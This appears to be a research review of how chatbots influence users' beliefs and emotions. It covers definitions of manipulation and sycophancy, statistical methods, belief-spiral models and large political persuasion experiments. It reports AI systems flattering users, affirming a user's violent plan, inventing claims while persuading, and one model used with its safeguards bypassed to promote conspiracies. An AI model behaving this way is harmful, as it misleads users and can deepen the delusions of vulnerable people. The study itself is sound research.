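# How language models influence users' emotions and beliefs, and how to measure it

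## What counts as influence, and how it is measured

A chatbot is a language model that a person talks to in ordinary language, whether its maker sells it as an assistant or a companion. People consult chatbots about tax forms, rashes, elections and family quarrels, and the answers can change what they believe, how they feel and what they do next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, estimates that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, and describes much of the resulting influence as benign or even beneficial. Psychologists, political scientists, clinicians and AI companies have tried to measure that influence, but they use methods that answer different questions and often use the same word for different things.

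### How a chatbot is made

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After billions of these adjustments, developers have a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model only completes text and does not follow instructions. If someone types in a question about headaches, the model may produce more questions about headaches, because a page containing that question could plausibly continue that way.

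Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that answers users. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same prediction task with a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

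A program can check a sum or a piece of code. Most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers ask people to rank alternative answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model can then grade far more answers than people could read. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OpenAI says its signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

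A finished chatbot is a text predictor that its developers have adjusted, many thousands of times, towards answers that graders approve of. The company that deploys it can also add standing instructions that the user never sees. Researchers use such instructions to make a chatbot argue for one side, so their experiments test the model and its instructions together. Different instructions might have given a different result.

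### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that would not have happened without the chatbot, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a man asks for a quick supper, the chatbot suggests lentils, and he cooks them when he would otherwise have ordered a pizza.

Persuasion is influence through messages meant to move someone towards a particular view or action. A clinic's chatbot is using persuasion when it gives an undecided patient reasons to have a flu jab. This is rational persuasion if the reasons are sound, the aim is open and the patient can weigh the matter for herself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats rational persuasion as the more benign kind.

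Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. For example, a shop's chatbot manipulates a hesitating customer if it says that two coats remain when the warehouse holds four hundred. Manipulation can target feelings and decisions as well as beliefs, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes all three in its definition. Manipulation differs from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented. Philosophers disagree about whether some nudges are also manipulative.

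The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups rival accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reasoning, trickery or pressure. Each gets some clear cases wrong. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging doesn't count, since a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. If every non-rational appeal counts, then so does dressing up for a job interview. The trickery account fits the coat example but not peer pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined two criteria, proposing that the manipulator works by "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. The definition at the start of the previous paragraph also combines two criteria and, like Rudinow's, doesn't explain what they have in common. This seems tolerable for measurement, because an experimenter needs to recognise a false stock count or a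 guilt trip in a transcript, which she can do without a theory of what unites them.

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and whether a language model can intend anything is disputed. Akbulut and colleagues keep the word "deliberately" in their definition but measure things that an observer can see. They measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, both when it is instructed to use them and when it is given only a covert goal. Separately, they measure efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because frequent cues may have little effect and rare ones a large effect. They acknowledge in a footnote that efficacy covers all the change, including any produced by honest arguments in the same conversation.

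None of these terms implies that the person ends up better or worse off. Sound arguments can persuade someone to make an investment that fails, and manipulation sometimes benefits its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether there is still something wrong with manipulating a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it undercuts a person's ability to decide, but may or may not have a harmful outcome. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically test for significant harm directly, because they would have to inflict it on volunteers. Instead, they measure small, reversible changes and use them to infer whether significant harm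 is likely.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a chatbot might call a woman's plan for a café impressive even though the plan leaves out the rent. Unlike persuasion, which tries to change people's views, sycophancy affirms the views they already hold. It can still count as influence if she signs a lease that a franker answer would have made her reconsider.

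Agreeing with a user is not always sycophancy, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore has annotators rate the validity of each user's claim before anyone judges the model's reply, so that justified agreement does not count against the model. Other researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticizes the resulting confusion but finds a shared concern that models put approval ahead of accuracy. The term now covers a wide range of behaviors. Standard tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, whether it echoes the user's politics, or whether its advice protects the user's self-image, and a model could pass one of these tests and fail another.

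One public example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

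The cause of sycophancy in language models is unsettled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human preferences could cause it. If people comparing answers tend to prefer the one that accepts their premise, the reward model gives agreement higher scores, and optimising against those scores strengthens the tendency. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked at three open models after each stage of training and place the main source earlier, in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Their models are small, and the leading companies do not publish intermediate versions of their own models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on those. The two positions are also less opposed than the titles suggest, since a later stage can amplify sycophancy that began in an earlier one.

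### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people how strongly they support a congestion charge, on a scale from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). After they talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, she asks them again, and average support has risen from 50 to 58. Did the chatbot cause the increase?

The model may not have caused the change in participants' answers. Bad traffic may have been in the news that week. Being asked about a policy also makes people think about it, and that alone can change their answer. Some participants guess what result the researcher wants and answer accordingly. And if she had recruited only people with unusually low scores, many of them would have moved back towards their normal answer anyway.

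The remedy is a control group. A researcher might randomly assign half of 2,000 people to talk with a persuasive chatbot and the other half to do something else, such as chat about cooking. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Comparing people who already use a chatbot with people who don't offers no such assurance. If users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, the app may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

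In the control group, support rises from 50 to 52, so 2 of the 8 points gained in the chatbot group would have come without the persuasive chatbot. The other 6 are the treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between people randomly given the chatbot and people randomly given something else. The before-and-after figure overstates the treatment effect by a third.

The size of a measured effect depends on what the control group does instead of talking to the chatbot, so effects from two experiments are comparable only if their control groups are comparable. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group reads information cards that lean the same way as the chatbot. The experiments therefore measure the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading. The same chatbot would probably have appeared more influential if the control group had chatted about cooking.

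The 6 in the example is in scale points, the unit used in most experiments on political persuasion. It does not mean that 6% of people changed their minds, but reviews often report changes in agreement as "percentage points", which makes this mistake easier to make. Everyone may have shifted by 6 points, or one person in ten may have shifted by 60 while the rest did not change, which would be a very different finding about who is susceptible. A rating also does not commit anyone to anything, so Akbulut and colleagues follow the final rating with tasks that ask people for a commitment in principle and then for money.

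### How sure, how big, how small

Another 2,000 people would not give exactly 6. How far the answer might wander depends on how widely individuals differ and how many of them took part. Let the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, be 25 points in each group. The standard error of the difference is then

25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.12 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 6, from about 3.8 to 8.2. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 people per group, the same 6-point estimate would have an interval from about −0.9 to 12.9, which includes zero.

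Studies of mood use questionnaires with other scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation to compare results across scales. This gives a standardised effect size called Cohen's d, which here is 6/25 = 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, d depends on how much participants' views differed to begin with, as well as on how far the chatbot moved them. If the standard deviation had been 15, the same 6-point effect would have given a d of 0.4.

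Flexibility in the analysis can mislead more than any of these problems. A team that measures twenty outcomes and tests each at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one "significant" result even if the chatbot has no effect. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by depositing a dated public plan before they collect data. The plan names the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which findings came from the plan. A preregistered study can still be bad if its control group is poorly chosen or its question is unimportant.

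A result that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that no test can show an effect to be exactly zero. Researchers can, however, show that it is smaller than some bound. They first state the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points in either direction, and then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −3 or lower and one to rule out an effect of +3 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, they can treat the effect as too small to matter. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

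A second chatbot, tested with the same group sizes and spread, might have an observed effect of 0.5 points. The 90% interval would run from about −1.3 to 2.3, which is inside the bounds, so the researchers could say that any effect is smaller than 3 points. With only 100 people per group, the interval would run from about −5.3 to 6.3, and the researchers would have learned very little, although a careless summary would report "no effect" in both cases. The original 6-point result has a 90% interval of roughly 4.2 to 7.8, which excludes both zero and anything as large as 10. It is therefore evidence against the view that the chatbot does nothing and also against the expectation that it will transform opinion.

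The conclusion depends on the bound, which researchers can't derive from statistics alone. A three-point effect may be trivial for attitudes to a congestion charge but decisive in a close referendum. Where neither theory nor practice offers a figure, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This is honest, but it means that the bound depends on the budget rather than on which effects matter. Narrower bounds require larger samples. To have an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond a d of 0.1 (2.5 points in the example), a study needs about 1,700 people in each group, compared with about 190 for a d of 0.3. The bound also belongs in the preregistration, because anyone who has already seen the result can pick a bound that it satisfies.

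### Which evidence answers which question

A randomised experiment can show whether a language model can influence people's emotions or beliefs. It is also the best source on the size of the effect, but only for the people, chatbot and control group it used. Tests with simulated users show what a model tends to write, but not whether manipulation would succeed, because that requires a real person to change their mind.

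Experiments may not show how often language models influence people in real use, because participants are paid to read the chatbot's messages. In ordinary life, the messages first have to reach people and then compete with everything else they hear. Records of real conversations provide some evidence, but mostly about what was said. Raters can mark a conversation for disempowerment potential, meaning that it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, without learning whether it did.

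The average effect across 1,000 people can be near zero even when one of them suffers serious harm. Clinical reports and court files describe such people in detail, but they have no control group and don't count the users who were unharmed.

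## Theories of why talking with a model changes people

A treatment effect of 6 points does not show what caused it. The chatbot may have supplied facts that the participants lacked (the information account), or they may have trusted it because it sounded like an expert (the testimony account). They may have grown fond of it (the relationship account), or it may have told them what they already half believed (the agreement account). Researchers have developed each of these explanations into a theory. All four can apply to the same conversation, but they differ on what would make the effect smaller.

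### Facts, and trust in whoever supplies them

According to the information account, chatbots change minds by producing many relevant claims quickly. A canvasser knows a few arguments for a congestion charge, while a chatbot can answer worries about disabled drivers and then deliveries, with a figure for each, in under a minute. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) proposed that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too weak or too generic, and found that belief fell by about 20% after tailored conversations.

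If the account is right, a chatbot should persuade much less when it is instructed not to use facts, and a leaflet that addresses the same worries should persuade nearly as well as a chatbot that can use them. If a chatbot that offered only sympathy changed opinions just as much, that would be evidence against the account. The account doesn't imply that people end up closer to the truth, since a claim only has to seem relevant to persuade. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed was as effective at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it.

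Most people cannot check most of what they hear, which philosophers call testimony, so they judge the speaker instead. Chatbots write fluent, confident prose on any subject, which in a person would suggest expertise. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which longer answers made users more confident even when the extra material was no more accurate, a result that is hard to explain by information alone.

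The testimony account predicts that the same words will persuade people more when they believe the source is better, and less once they have caught the source in an error. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a test with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. Presenting the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert made no difference. This counts against the idea that people defer to human experts in particular. It is weaker evidence against the account as a whole, because participants may have trusted both sources equally, and several well-organised paragraphs can make a source seem credible whatever its label.

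A chatbot's output may not be testimony, because testimony usually requires a speaker who means to inform. Freiman (2023) rejects the concept of testimony for chatbots. He also rejects treating a chatbot as an instrument like a thermometer, because people read signs off an instrument but get sentences from a chatbot. Psychologists don't have to settle this question, because their account requires only that people respond as if a knowledgeable speaker had written the words.

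*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a more thorough form of reliance, in which people depend on an AI system to form and maintain their beliefs. An experiment that measures one opinion before and after one conversation would probably not detect this change in where people get their opinions.

### Attachment and shared delusions

According to the relationship account, users become attached to a chatbot because it remembers details such as a sister's name, replies kindly and picks up their way of talking. They then give its words more weight, much as they would a friend's. If so, its influence should grow over weeks, be larger for lonely people and shrink when its memory is switched off. It would count against the account if influence were the same in a first conversation as after a month of daily use, or if users became more attached but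 their beliefs didn't change.

The effect of warmth is hard to test on its own because making a model warmer can also change its other behavior. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that training five models to write warmer replies raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points. An experimenter who makes a chatbot warmer may therefore also make it more agreeable and less accurate, and won't know which change affected the participants.

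In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler makes the stronger claim that people can hallucinate *with* AI. The word "hallucinate" usually describes a chatbot producing a falsehood, which treats the error as something that comes from outside and that the user merely accepts. Osler draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend across a person and the tools or people they rely on. How far it extends depends on things like trust, ease of access and personalisation.

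In one example, Osler adapts a 1998 thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds a New York museum by looking it up in a notebook he always carries, and Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot. The chatbot includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among Otto's favourite places, and he searches Manhattan for it. In her view, the chatbot has distorted his remembering, which is worse than giving him one wrong fact.

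In her other main example, the false belief starts with the person. Jaswant Singh Chail believed that he was a trained assassin and told his Replika companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The companion affirmed both the belief and the plan. A diary could have recorded the plan, but the companion also replied, and Osler thinks this made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality. She calls the chatbot a "quasi-Other", meaning that people can experience it as a conversation partner even when they know it is not a person.

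Osler uses "hallucination" loosely, and says that readers who dislike the word can take her argument to be about delusions. A sceptic could accept her examples and still say that the chatbot caused or encouraged a delusion that existed only in the user's head. Taking the chatbot away might help to decide between the two descriptions, because a belief that partly depends on the continuing exchange should weaken more than one the user simply learned from it. According to Morrin and colleagues, a short break may weaken conviction in some cases, while in others the delusion persists, so clinical experience doesn't clearly favour either description.

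### When agreement looks like evidence

The agreement account starts from the idea that training on human approval tends to reward sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if, among the answers the model would already give, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that do not. The paper proposes subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop the increase.

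This account predicts that people who start on opposite sides will move further apart. It cannot explain a chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory. Approval may also not explain all of the agreement, some of which may come from a general tendency to adopt whatever the prompt contains. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the claim is attributed to the user. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, the models more often agreed with the source.

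Bayes' rule shows why agreement can be so convincing even to a careful reasoner. Suppose a user gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. She thinks the chatbot agrees with 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so agreement is some evidence of truth. In fact, it agrees regardless. Her odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each agreement multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

0.25 × (0.80 / 0.30) ≈ 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

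A second agreement takes her to 64%, a third to 83% and a fifth to 97%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot agrees more often with true claims than with false ones, and she makes the error worse by counting each repetition as new evidence. A user who knew that the chatbot always agrees would use a ratio of 1 and stay at 20%.

It also helps to suspect that the chatbot always agrees. A third user might think the chatbot is equally likely to always agree or to follow the 80% and 30% pattern. Her confidence rises to about 27% after two agreements and then drifts back towards 20%, because unbroken agreement suggests that the chatbot agrees with everything.

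### Formal models of the spiral

Real conversations are less uniform, since a chatbot may flatter in one reply and inform in the next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a mixture. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of data, each with a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the truth. Its reply is either impartial, reporting one of the two at random, or sycophantic, making whatever claim, true or invented, would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule as though every reply were impartial, and her new belief affects what she says next.

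The team ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all replies were. It happened less often at every level with a chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion. The false beliefs therefore came partly from false information and partly from the feedback loop between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies.

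Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less frequent, but their rate still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could select the truths that suited the user. Giving the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works, though not of how often this one was sycophantic, helped more. Spirals stayed above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, and became rarer from 60%, where the pattern is easy to detect. The researchers cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for real models, so it's unclear whether a real chatbot would fall above or below that point. Some risk remained with both remedies in place, and the informed user was more vulnerable to selective truths than to fabrications, probably because selective truths are harder to notice.

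The paper seems to go too far in treating its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral. Bayes' rule is a standard for using evidence, and a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot would never spiral. The simulated user also hears from nobody but the chatbot for 100 rounds. The simulated rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many real users will spiral, but they show that a spiral can happen without lies or bad reasoning.

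*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds outside evidence to a different model, which simplifies the chatbot's neural network to a linear function. The user's belief can settle into either of two stable states, one accurate and one delusional. Outside evidence restores the accurate belief only if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback that sustains the delusion. If real beliefs behave this way, one decisive demonstration might correct a delusion even after a series of mild doubts from relatives had little effect.

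*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating sycophancy as biased sampling. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world, and a Bayesian user would get closer to the truth by seeing more of them. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were correct. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many users then stays the same. Suppose 100 people each think a claim has a 20% chance of being true. About 20 will tell the chatbot that it is true and 80 that it is false, and almost everyone in both groups will become more confident in what they said. The average belief will still be 20%, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect.

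One experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by 2" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both rules. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random numbers, though more people in the random group failed to give a final rating, which may have distorted the confidence comparison. Among those using a chatbot instructed to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples may matter more than the flattering tone. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer.

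Evidence from real conversations is less direct. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to about 390,000 messages between chatbots and users with delusional beliefs. A model in which each side influenced the other fitted significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But with so many messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could also have affected the user's messages in ways neither model captures. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) found the same two-way pattern in 300 simulated conversations with no human participants.

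### Memory, warmth and agreement as settings

In the Bayesian example, the two rates that the user assigned to the chatbot determined how much each agreement changed her belief. Writing in *AI & Society*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues use "precision" for the weight a person gives to a chatbot's statements, and argue that developers can raise or lower it through settings they call "interaction dials". Suppose the chatbot remembers the user's earlier conversations and answers warmly, and she comes to think it agrees with 90% of true claims and only 10% of false ones. A single agreement would then raise her belief in the claim from 20% to 69%, instead of to 40% as before, although she has learned nothing new about the claim.

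Memory lets a chatbot return to earlier themes, which may make it seem more reliable and more like a person. A warm manner may make people readier to change their beliefs. Training that rewards agreement may make their conviction grow faster, while training that rewards well-judged disagreement may slow it. The paper's list of settings also includes the speed of replies, the sound of the voice and the randomness of the wording. It leaves out sycophancy, which the paper treats as the result of several settings together. The paper compares the settings to psychiatric drugs because both may change beliefs in a similar direction, but it does not claim that a chatbot has the same effects on the brain.

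This framework combines the testimony, relationship and agreement accounts, and randomised trials could test its predictions by changing one setting at a time. Giving a model more memory should make users' convictions grow faster and lead them to consult fewer opposing sources. Making the model disagree more should make users more willing to revise a belief after it is contradicted. If these predictions clearly failed, that would count against the framework.

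So far this work is conceptual, as is Osler's, and neither paper measured harm. Morrin and colleagues list hypothesized effects for each dial, but they say nobody yet knows which settings matter most. They also acknowledge that heavy chatbot use may sometimes be an early symptom of a delusion that was developing anyway.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers and AI researchers usually distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Making sound and relevant claims counts as persuasion, while a companion app making users feel guilty whenever they say goodbye counts as manipulation. Selective truths are harder to classify. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot that states only facts gives its user genuine reasons, but she can still become certain of something false because she doesn't know how it chose those facts.

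Between people, whether such cases count as manipulation often depends on intention. A manager who tells a rival only the good points of a posting abroad is manipulating her if he does it to get her out of the office, but is just careless if he forgot the bad points.

If a shop gives its chatbot hidden instructions to invent a shortage of coats, the shop intends the deception and the chatbot is its tool. Training can also make a model influence users in ways that no one intended. OpenAI says it did not set out to produce flattery when it began rewarding its model for thumbs-up clicks.

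A sceptic can say that the model itself has no intentions because it only predicts text. *Technological folie à deux* avoids this problem with "belief" by using the word, when applied to a chatbot, to mean its capacity to role-play someone who has beliefs, and "intention" could be defined the same way. Others would look at behaviour. If a system keeps pushing a person towards one view and changes tactics whenever one fails, it is useful to say that its goal is to persuade them of that view, whatever is happening inside the system.

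Sycophancy does badly on this behavioural test. Chandra and colleagues point out that the simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing its user of anything. It validates whatever she said last, so if she changed her mind, it would validate her new view. A chatbot instructed to win her vote would keep pushing in the same direction even after she changed her mind.

Some philosophers therefore prefer to say chatbots bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard to whether the words are true. Osler reports the objection that this, too, describes a program as if it were a person. Still, calling a model indifferent to truth assumes much less about it than saying it plans to deceive.

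A definition of manipulation that requires intent would exclude most belief spirals, even those that ended badly. But a definition without that requirement would be too broad, since it would include a stopped clock that misleads someone about the time. Negligence may fit the spirals better, because it depends on whether a developer should have foreseen the harm, not on whether anyone intended it.

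## Experiments on political opinions and factual beliefs

In most political experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to argue for one side. The largest project of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December. It reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, but many people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 distinct individuals. They held more than 91,000 conversations.

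### Nine minutes of argument

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each participant rated three statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. The participant then talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly chose the model, which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed and whether it had any information about the participant. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

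On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written. A message by GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. So reading the message accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and the rest may be due as much to the extra time and material in a conversation as to the back-and-forth.

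Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects, of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no evidence that interaction or tailoring persuaded people more than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues think their much larger sample is enough to conclude that conversation is more persuasive. They are probably right for these models and this audience. A smaller study could miss a gain of 3 points.

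### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The project's main purpose was to find out what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. The table gives the effect before each change and the gain from the change.

| Change | Gain (scale points) | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
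| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant | 7.3 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same reward-model method (leading companies' models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |

The effect of size was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained, size wasn't reliably related to persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both of which are probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come mostly from post-training. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, and nothing suggests that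 it was trying to make the model better at politics.

The reward model worked like the ones developers use to make chatbots helpful, except that it predicted changes of opinion instead of approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on about 56,000 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one most likely to change the participant's opinion. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large companies can't be relied on to keep persuasive chatbots away from people who want one.

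Personalisation had less effect than its reputation suggests. The researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than a point. These results give little support to the fear that a chatbot will find the arguments that work on each voter in particular, though an extra 0.4 points could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. Personal data may add little because people mostly respond to the same arguments.

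### More claims, and more wrong ones

The eight strategies included storytelling, appeals to what other people think, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than all of them. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

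Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, and compared a sample of its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions.

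This is the best large-scale evidence for the information account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the researchers randomised the instructions, which also changed other aspects of the conversation. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly perfect.

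A second model with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The share was also about 13 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one.

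One large Llama model persuaded no better when the team told it to make information up than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. This suggests that the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. I would not rely on this result alone, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the instruction hardly changed what participants read.

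However, a separate analysis of all the conditions supports the same conclusion. After accounting for the total number of claims, it found that inaccurate claims had no additional effect. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined the best model, instructions and training. In the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these 500 conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole project.

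### Voters with a real election ahead

Opinions on a policy issue may be easier to change than a choice between two famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's preference between presidential candidates. Before the 2024 US election, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters*, and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

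*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Someone who moves from 95 to 91 on this scale will still vote for Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points, and the average shift in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland was about ten points.

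The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. Other figures in the paper are larger because they compare people who talked with opposing chatbots, which moved them in opposite directions. In Canada, for example, people who talked with the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than people who talked with the one for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Support for Carney among those who talked with his chatbot rose by only 5.0 points, so a campaign with the only chatbot should expect to gain less than the 8.4-point difference.

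In the United States, the chatbots also made supporters of their own candidate more likely to say they would vote, by 2 to 3 points. Responses had little room to increase, since the median participant was already at 100. In Canada, the overall effect on turnout among supporters was not significant.

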